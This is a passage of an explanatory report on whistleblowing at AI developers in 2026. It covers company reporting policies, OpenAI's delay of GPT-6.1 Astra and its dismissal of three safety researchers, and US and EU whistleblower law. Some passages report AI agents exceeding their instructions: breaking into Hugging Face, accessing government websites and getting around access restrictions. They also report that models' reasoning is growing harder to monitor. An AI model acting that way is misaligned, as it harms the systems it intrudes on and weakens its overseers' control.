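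AIWI also praised the policy's new deadlines of two business days to acknowledge a report and 30 days to provide an update. However, OpenAI sets these deadlines only for reports of misconduct and gives none for safety concerns. Even with a 30-day deadline, in a launch like GPT-4o's the company could finish its tests and release the model before the employee heard back.

For most former staff, OpenAI has met the first request in the June 2024 letter. It has also met part of the second. Its reporting line is anonymous, but Compliance decides whether a concern reaches the board, and no independent organisation receives a copy. Staff are free to go to regulators or Congress without telling the company, but the policy lists media leaks as misconduct, with no exception for someone who has tried every other route. An appendix notes that EU law protects public disclosure in limited circumstances.

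In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower whistleblowing policy that covers only suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI welcomed the company's commitment to monitor how well the system works and noted that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had acted without being prompted by a scandal. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. This is awkward because an employee who thinks a release broke the scaling policy may have to report it to one of the two executives who approved the release.

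Employees have good reason to care who receives their reports. AIWI cites figures showing that 75% of the people behind successful SEC cases in 2021 had reported internally first, and that internal reporters accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. If both figures described the same group, internal reporters would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the SEC. The groups differ, so this is only a rough indication, but it makes sense that a company can more easily punish people it knows have complained.

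As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish theirs, a developer it has not named sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

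## Safety staff in 2026: a public letter, a delayed model and three dismissals

Thirteen people signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a public letter about the risks of their work, this time alongside some of their bosses. Within ten weeks of the letter, OpenAI had delayed a model because of its researchers' concerns and dismissed three of its safety staff.

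### "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington*. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, in a passage quoted by Reece (2026).

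The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause. If companies agreed to slow down together, each would want to check that the others were doing so, but outsiders currently can't see what a company is training.

On the first day, 1,134 people signed the letter. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 867 signed by name and 267 anonymously. Willison later counted 1,324 signatories. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed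 the letter by the next day.

The companies could easily endorse the letter because it didn't criticise any release or commit them to anything, including a delay. The number of signatures is good evidence that concern about the pace of AI was widespread inside the companies, but it is little evidence of what happens to an employee who objects to a particular decision. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories stayed anonymous, even though some of the most senior people in the industry had signed openly. Some may just have wanted privacy, but others were presumably worried about their jobs.

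Pachocki went further than the letter in an essay published on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. But he also saw a strong argument for training much smarter models quickly, because people would need them for defence. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, thought OpenAI had not entirely resolved the tension between these positions.

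### The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

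An agent is more useful if it keeps working after an error message. But a persistent agent may also treat an access restriction as another obstacle to get around, as OpenAI's long-running model had done earlier in the year when it posted its results on GitHub. Training a model to be less persistent in general would make it worse at its tasks, so the developer has to teach it which obstacles it may try to overcome.

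Jain described the kind of fault but not how serious it was. She didn't give the rate at which the model exceeded its instructions or the maximum acceptable rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra narrowly missed a fixed standard or OpenAI's leaders decided that the results looked bad.

The delay is still encouraging. In May 2024, OpenAI's safety staff had to fit their tests around the GPT-4o launch date that the company's leaders had set. This time the staff's concerns changed the date, and nobody had to resign or talk to a newspaper first.

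Circumstances made the decision to delay easier. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was due at the White House on the Tuesday for a meeting about AI safety, and releasing a model known to act without authorisation that week would have been embarrassing. OpenAI was also already selling the original Astra, so delaying an upgrade harmed its business less than holding back its only competitive model would have. By mid-November, about seven weeks later, it had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The delay doesn't show that safety staff would win the same argument when OpenAI was under less scrutiny and a rival was about to launch.

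### Three dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang had coined the term "pacing" that the July letter made popular.

OpenAI said the three dismissed safety researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on. It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a statement on 9 October, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

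The researchers gave their side on 8 October in individual posts and a four-page joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The table summarises their accounts.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Studied whether people can monitor models' reasoning; technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he made every effort to follow the policies of the time |
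| Mikita Balesni | Tested models' alignment; worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable | He was speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and top executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-led work on safety cases | She accessed an executive's email | She had been using the account for recruiting and had asked IT to remove her access; she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes |

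Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

The three addressed their letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee and the internal Safety Advisory Group. They denied leaking information about Astra to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about security concerns over a technique behind the model. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo, and said OpenAI had never raised it with them or given them a chance to respond.

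Most of the letter is about the staff who remained. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside evaluators inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR or give it less access.

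### What remains unproved

OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether settled rules existed at the time. OpenAI says the researchers violated "clear policies". The researchers say the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Comparing dated copies of the policies with the dates of Korbak's messages to METR would do much to resolve this. By mid-October OpenAI had not said publicly which policy each person broke, what information was involved or who received it.

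Wang's account should be fairly easy to check. If it is accurate, OpenAI has a record of her request to IT and her message to the executive, and the email was a weak reason for dismissing her. The dismissal could still be fair, since the company alleges more than one violation.

The motive is much harder to establish. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, but the evidence is mainly what managers told the researchers in conversation and the suspicious timing. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, pointed out that two days before the dismissals OpenAI had signed a White House accord committing it to work with an independent evaluator. Koch and his co-authors campaign for whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. The timing may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because an investigation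 thorough enough to justify three dismissals would probably have started well before the accord.

OpenAI may also have been vague for innocent reasons, since employers often avoid discussing dismissals in detail because of privacy rules or the risk of a lawsuit. A search for the source of the September leak might have turned up several unrelated violations, which would explain why OpenAI dismissed three people at once for apparently different conduct. This is speculation, but it fits the known facts about as well as the theory that OpenAI planned to punish the people closest to METR.

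The public evidence therefore doesn't establish either retaliation or serious misconduct. The dismissals may affect other employees in much the same way in either case. An OpenAI employee who has to brief an outside evaluator now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over the handling of information, but may not know what they did wrong, so the safest response is to share less.

This matters for outside evaluation because investigators rely on staff to tell them which records exist and which are important. METR's investigators had six days in OpenAI's offices and an enormous number of records. If staff are afraid to volunteer information, investigators may find only what they already know to ask for.

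The researchers' worst fear about METR has not come true so far. On 16 November OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations in a pilot programme for embedded assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The others are Goodfire, Transluce and Apollo Research, where Balesni was a founding member. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff will work at OpenAI and review the company's internal alignment tests.

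Their concern about access looks better founded. Altman pledged in September to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, but many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), although he thought OpenAI had chosen good partners and deserved credit for starting the programme voluntarily.

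### Other departures and the merger of safety into research

A similar dispute preceded the October dismissals. In January OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, and she called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Here too, the company gave a reason unrelated to her objection, and outsiders have no good way to test it.

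In February the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the adverts and keep them from influencing answers. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Hitzig thought the company would come under strong financial pressure to break its own rules. Outsiders can assess her objection more easily than most, because the promises are public and users can watch whether OpenAI keeps them.

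OpenAI also reorganised its safety staff twice in 2026. Early in the year it disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the seven members to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The Next Web has described it as the successor to Superalignment, which OpenAI dissolved in 2024, but that probably overstates the loss, because Superalignment had done technical research on controlling powerful systems.

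The second, more important change came before GPT-6.1 Astra's delay, when OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, and Johannes Heidecke left after two years as head of safety systems. Jain replaced him, at first as interim head. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

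Chen has a reasonable case. A separate safety team may see a model only when it is nearly finished, and by then fixing a deep fault could mean repeating months of training. Researchers who are present from the start can object while the model is still easy to change, and they are more likely to understand how it works. OpenAI's failures in 2026 offer some support, since the July attack happened during research, long before any final check for launch.

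Critics reply that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less power to block a product. The team's leader reports to someone who is also responsible for producing better models and may have to choose between that goal and safety. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the merged organisation can still hold back a model, but it is only one case, and OpenAI made the decision under intense public pressure.

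### What gives safety staff influence over a release

Accident investigators in other industries have faced the same question about independence. In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During the flight, engineers had requested images of a wing that debris had struck during launch, but managers did not pursue the requests. The board that investigated the accident found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs.

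This counts against the structure OpenAI chose. Chen argues that safety staff should learn about problems early, whereas the Columbia board was concerned with authority. A company could address both concerns by placing safety researchers in every model team and having someone outside the research organisation decide their pay and promotions. That would cost more and cause some friction, but it would answer the critics and keep the advantages Chen describes.

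Formal authority to delay a release is the most direct form of influence, but ordinary safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic don't have it. Executives make the final decision. OpenAI's September proposal for training runs includes a veto, but senior managers would hold it.

Even a team with authority can give way under pressure. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch. NASA had asked for Thiokol's recommendation so that the company could object, but NASA was also a large customer that the managers had to keep happy.

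Direct access to the board gives staff another route when executives disagree with them. A board can overrule the chief executive only if it hears about the problem in time, and OpenAI's board did not before ChatGPT launched. Access doesn't necessarily protect the person who uses it. Balesni says he had been discussing his work with board members before he lost his job, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's disputed account of his 2024 dismissal also involves a memo to the board.

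People will use their formal rights only if their jobs are secure. American aviation offers a useful model. Pilots who accidentally break a rule and report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. The regulator waives some penalties so that it can learn about mistakes. The scheme doesn't cover deliberate violations, and it protects pilots from the regulator, not from their employers. If Wang's account is right, OpenAI did roughly the opposite by dismissing someone over an accident she had reported within minutes. Other employees who make such a mistake may decide not to report it.

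Colleagues' norms also matter, though less visibly. In the 1990s the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in a small number of hospital units, expecting better teams to make fewer. Instead, the units with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded error rates. Edmondson concluded that their nurses were probably more willing to report mistakes, and her later work found that teams learn more when members feel safe admitting errors and asking questions. A rise in internal complaints at an AI developer can therefore be a good sign, and the board should worry if a year passes without any.

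OpenAI seems to have had a strong norm of speaking openly. 394 of its employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", and the three dismissed researchers describe a company where people could disagree openly and managers encouraged them to consult outside experts, though they thought this was changing. By contrast, xAI's safety team was reportedly so small in 2025 that one resignation could have halved it, and a team that size can hardly develop norms of its own.

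Staff who can't influence a company from inside can still leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI on pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a model. His resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days and helped bring three senators from opposing sides of the AI debate together behind one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He was due to testify on 5 October before New York's city council, whose speaker had called for AI whistleblowers to come forward (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Coxon had far more influence on lawmakers after leaving than most employees ever have, but he gave up any say in Anthropic's next release.

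### How much weight to give insiders

Insiders know things that outsiders don't, and they have sometimes been right when the company's account was wrong. For example, Microsoft first denied Daniel Kokotajlo's claim about the Bing test in India but later admitted it.

The dismissed researchers also wrote that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and other evidence supports this regardless of why OpenAI dismissed them. Pachocki, who has reason to want people to trust OpenAI's models, had written a month earlier that the company's ability to rely on models' written reasoning was "progressively diminishing". He added that models can now complete some complex tasks without writing out any reasoning. Astra's system card supports the researchers' claim too.

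Journalists and courts can check an employee's claim that a test lasted a week, but claims about the future are harder to verify. Coxon warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. His experience of building models makes his opinion worth hearing, but no internal document could confirm it. Platformer made a related complaint in 2024, that the "Right to Warn" signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details.

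Financial interests make both sides' motives harder to judge. Coxon left before his equity vested, which counts in his favour. Executives' warnings are more ambiguous, because talk of danger might frighten investors or persuade them that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*. Former employees and the companies they are in dispute with also have reputations to protect.

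Selection is probably the least appreciated problem. The public hears from insiders who are worried enough to speak, not from a random sample. Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff, and each has a 5% chance of strongly objecting to a sound release. The chance that at least one of them objects is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. One objection is therefore almost no evidence against a release, unless it comes with facts that others can check. If 30% of the staff would object to an unsound release, outsiders should expect about 30 objections to an unsound release and five to a sound one, so the number of objectors is much more informative than whether anyone objected. But colleagues influence each other, and 30 people who have all read the same memo may hold far fewer than 30 independent opinions.

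If nine out of ten objectors keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs, the unsound release produces only three public objections, fewer than the five a sound release would produce at a company where everyone speaks freely. Outsiders who compared the companies by public objections would then wrongly judge the company with the unsound release to be safer.

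## Whistleblower laws for AI company staff

A law against retaliation could persuade more of these silent objectors to speak up. But most American whistleblower laws mainly protect reports of illegal acts, as the "Right to Warn" signatories complained in 2024. In 2025, 22 groups backing a new federal law wrote that technology workers' disclosures were "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

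The United States has no single whistleblower law that covers everyone (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a law. Private-sector workers mostly have protections tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most state laws cover only violations of law. New York's law also covers dangers to public health and safety, and it protects contractors.

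California partly closed this gap for AI companies in January 2026. Congress is considering a bill that would go further in some respects, and the European Union has extended its general whistleblower rules to cover breaches of its AI Act.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed that threshold, though the list is probably longer now.

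All employees of these companies can report a suspected violation of law, including SB 53. California's general whistleblower law already protected reports of suspected violations, but SB 53 expanded what employees can report by giving companies new legal duties. For example, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must now follow its published safety framework. An employee who reasonably believes it has not done so can tell the state's attorney general.

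Only "covered employees" can report a danger that breaks no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition: employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do this in one of three ways:

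- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

Few of the harms in the cases since 2019 would qualify. A chatbot that encourages suicidal users may harm more than 50 people, but it harms them one at a time and in none of the listed ways. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer, because OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without effective oversight. But an employee who foresaw the attack would have needed reason to expect mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. LawAI points out that New York's law can cover serious harm to one person.

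It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the term might include anyone who works on information security, because theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, but a court could limit it to part of the safety team. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the state could make up for the law's weaknesses by how it interprets the law.

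Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Under the text published by FindLaw, the company must update the employee who made the report every month and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. A quarterly report could easily reach the board after a rushed release.

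An employee can use this channel in good faith but is protected against retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause". LawAI notes that someone who reports an honest worry on weak evidence may therefore have no claim if the company identifies them and retaliates, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify them.

A worker who suffers retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask a court for an injunction to protect them while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. The state's own penalty is much weaker: a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, which is less than 0.002% of a large developer's annual revenue.

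### The September amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Lawmakers narrowed the protections between 2 and 5 September 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The California Legislature's analysis lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details, and his office would not say who had been involved.

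Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said companies feared that insiders would reveal proprietary information, and that protecting too many people would increase the number who used the law unfairly.

Any employee can report a developer's breach of its safety framework before it causes harm, because the breach itself violates the law. The Public Press therefore goes too far when it reports that SB 53 protects safety reports only after someone has been hurt, except for reports of a predicted catastrophe. The stronger criticism is that few people can report a danger that breaks no law, and only if the danger is very large.

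### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. The House version is H.R.3460. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a security failure that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. The second is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger.

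Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the standard as good faith. The bill's wording is somewhat stricter, because the worker must "reasonably" believe that the conduct qualifies. A worker whose reasonable belief turned out to be wrong would still be protected, but sincerity alone would not be enough.

Workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. No contract could waive these rights, not even an agreement to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court.

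A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days. A worker who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

Double back pay may be worth less to AI company staff than it sounds, because courts might not count equity. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cite self-reported figures that put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash half, doubling it would only replace a year's lost pay. The bill may already cover equity, but courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares, so Gitau and colleagues want Congress to name equity explicitly.

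They also want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond appropriately. With those words in place, a worker might have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could point to almost any meeting or memo as its response. Deleting them seems right, because a company that was dealing with the danger could still explain this to the regulator and would lose only the ability to punish the person who reported it.

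Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, co-wrote several of these analyses. The analyses consistently favour broader protection, but their descriptions of the bill mostly match its text.

The bill was still in the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections.

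### The European Union's rules

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and each member state puts it into effect through national law. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide for whistleblowers that the Directive explicitly covers violations of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, started enforcing the Act the same day, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

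The Directive protects employees, contractors, suppliers, volunteers, job applicants and former workers, along with colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, but they don't need to prove a violation. They can report directly to a public authority without first reporting to the company. Organisations with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel that acknowledges a report within seven days and gives feedback within three months.

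Like most American laws, the Directive covers breaches of law and not danger as such. This matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may itself be a violation. But Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether this duty covers a risk that arises only from internal deployment. If it doesn't, an employee who had warned about OpenAI's July tests might not have been protected under these rules.

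The Directive protects someone in California who has an EU employment contract, but most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic presumably have American contracts. National laws also vary in quality, and in 2024 the Commission found that several member states needed to improve theirs.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets anyone with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models report anonymously to the AI Office in any EU language. They can also answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within fourteen whether the matter falls under its powers, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. An engineer in San Francisco could apparently use the tool, but would have to rely mainly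 on anonymity for protection.

### A contractor reports a skipped evaluation

Suppose a large developer hires an independent contractor to test its models. The contractor comes to believe the company released a model without running an evaluation it had promised in its safety framework. The contractor tells a manager, then a regulator and finally a journalist, and the company ends the contract. The table shows whether each disclosure would be protected.

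| Person told | California's SB 53 | Proposed US Act, if passed | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | No, though an employee would be protected | Only if the omission broke federal law or ignored a substantial and specific danger | Yes, if the contractor reasonably believes the omission broke the AI Act |
| Regulator | No, though an employee would be protected | Same condition as for the manager | Same condition, with no need to wait for the manager's answer |
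| Journalist | No, even for an employee | No | Only after the regulator fails to act in time, or in special circumstances |

In California, the contractor is unprotected because they are not an employee. LawAI thinks someone who worked full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they were really an employee. An employee would not have to show that the missing test endangered anyone, because failing to follow the framework already violates SB 53.

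Where the company made the promise also matters. If it promised the test in a blog post or at an international summit, an employee would probably have to argue that the promise was a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A promise to test whether a chatbot flatters its users would not qualify.

The proposed federal law would cover the contractor but might not cover the complaint. Luskin points out that the bill does not expressly include a company's failure to follow its own safety procedures, and says Congress should add such failures, citing GPT-4o's rushed tests as an example. The contractor would have to argue that the company had ignored a specific danger, which is difficult when the missing test was meant to find out whether the danger existed. The argument would be much stronger if an earlier version of the model had already shown a dangerous ability.

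In Europe, the contractor could cite the AI Act's requirement that developers evaluate their most capable models. Using the company's official reporting channel would be safer than mentioning the problem to a manager in conversation, because the Directive's protection depends on using the right channels.

The Directive's chapter on *Public Disclosures* would then protect the contractor if they spoke to a journalist after the regulator failed to take appropriate action within its deadline, normally three months. The protection would apply sooner if the contractor had reasonable grounds to believe that the public was in imminent danger or that going to the regulator risked retaliation.

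If the six-week half-life that Vercel measured among its customers held more widely, more than three-quarters of a model's use would move elsewhere within three months. Except in an emergency, the protection would help the public find out what had happened but do little to stop it.

### Journalists and outside evaluators

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect people who speak to newspapers, such as the sources on GPT-4o's testing. They also would not have resolved Daniel Kokotajlo's dilemma over his equity, because he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public, not only to officials.

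Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect public disclosure under conditions similar to the EU's. A worker could go public if official channels had failed, if there was a serious and imminent danger, or if reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation. The researchers acknowledge that this would be new in American law, but argue that it could be a lighter alternative to detailed regulation, because companies could move quickly and the public would still hear about serious risks.

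The main objection to protecting employees who go public is that nobody can take back a published secret. If an article explains how to make a model help with a weapon, the warning may do more harm than the model's release. The safest of the proposed conditions protects employees only after reporting channels have failed to respond by a deadline, because a court can check whether the deadline passed. Protecting employees who believe that using those channels would be futile is riskier, since an angry employee can easily believe it.

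Reports made through official channels in California may also produce no action. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, lacks clear powers to make them change anything. A covered employee could therefore report a catastrophic but lawful danger, keep their job, and still see the release go ahead. This strengthens the case for protecting some disclosures to the public.

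SB 53 protects staff who report to a federal authority, which should include the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, but not staff who report to a private organisation such as the outside evaluator METR. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 therefore could not claim its protection based on their contact with METR alone.

External evaluators have even less protection. Staff of independent testing organisations are usually neither employees nor contractors of the developer, so neither American text clearly covers them. A developer can't dismiss them, but it can stop working with their organisation. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting anyone who has access to a non-public model under a written agreement. That would include the embedded assessors OpenAI began to admit in November.

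Definitions like these can decide cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after Enron's collapse, protects people who report fraud at public companies. Gitau and colleagues cite two lawmakers who wrote the Act and complained that the Labor Department's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases. Many failed because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. Congress later changed the law to include subsidiaries.

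### Trade secrets and rewards

Companies' fear of losing trade secrets helped to shape SB 53. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a commentary on an earlier draft, also objected to its "easily abused whistleblower protections". But removing contractors from those protections was a crude response, because a contractor who gives the attorney general a document exposes no more than an employee who does the same.

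The EU instead limits what a person can reveal. They may disclose a trade secret only if this is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest. This addresses the companies' concern more directly, but a worker may struggle to judge what is necessary before seeing a lawyer. American trade secret law already lets people give a secret to an official in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Like most whistleblower laws, it therefore doesn't cover reports about legal conduct.

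Some American laws also provide payments for whistleblowers. The SEC, for example, gives them between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in cases above a certain size. Luskin cites figures that attribute about 70%, or nearly $53 billion, of the money the Justice Department recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023 to whistleblowers' tips. That is good evidence that rewards can help expose fraud, but fraud usually leaves financial records, and a prediction that a model will become dangerous is much harder to verify.

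The AI bill offers whistleblowers no rewards. Luskin explains that Congress usually creates them only when it sets standards for a whole industry. A reward paid from penalties requires a rule that a company can break and a fine large enough to share. SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share would be at most $300,000, just over half the median annual pay of an Anthropic engineer. Rewards could also tempt staff to delay reporting a fault until it became a violation with a large fine. Protecting the equity that staff have already earned is probably more urgent than offering rewards.

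Staff at companies that have sold shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026, may also be able to use existing protections and rewards for securities whistleblowers. If a company misled investors about its safety testing, an employee could report this to the SEC as a securities violation.

### Proving retaliation

A manager who dismisses someone for reporting a concern is unlikely to put that reason in writing. SB 53 therefore requires the worker to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway. The federal bill uses the same approach. In the EU, the employer has to show that its action was unrelated to the report.

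Gitau and colleagues want Congress to go further by creating a presumption of retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report. California's SB 497 already creates such a presumption, which the company can rebut with evidence. If a company dismisses 4% of its staff each year for unrelated reasons, about 1% of the people who make a report would lose their jobs within 90 days by coincidence. The presumption would therefore occasionally apply to an innocent employer, which could usually rebut it with good records.

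The presumption helps only if the original complaint was protected. The safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had opposed its plan for erotica. That risk would not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, so the law would give her no claim based on the danger alone, even if she had objected formally.

Employees on work visas who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country. The bill does not mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose letting these workers stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending, if they make a credible case that the company retaliated.

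Courts will determine how much protection the new wording gives staff. Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI is unlikely to test SB 53's protections, because the company dismissed him before they took effect.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

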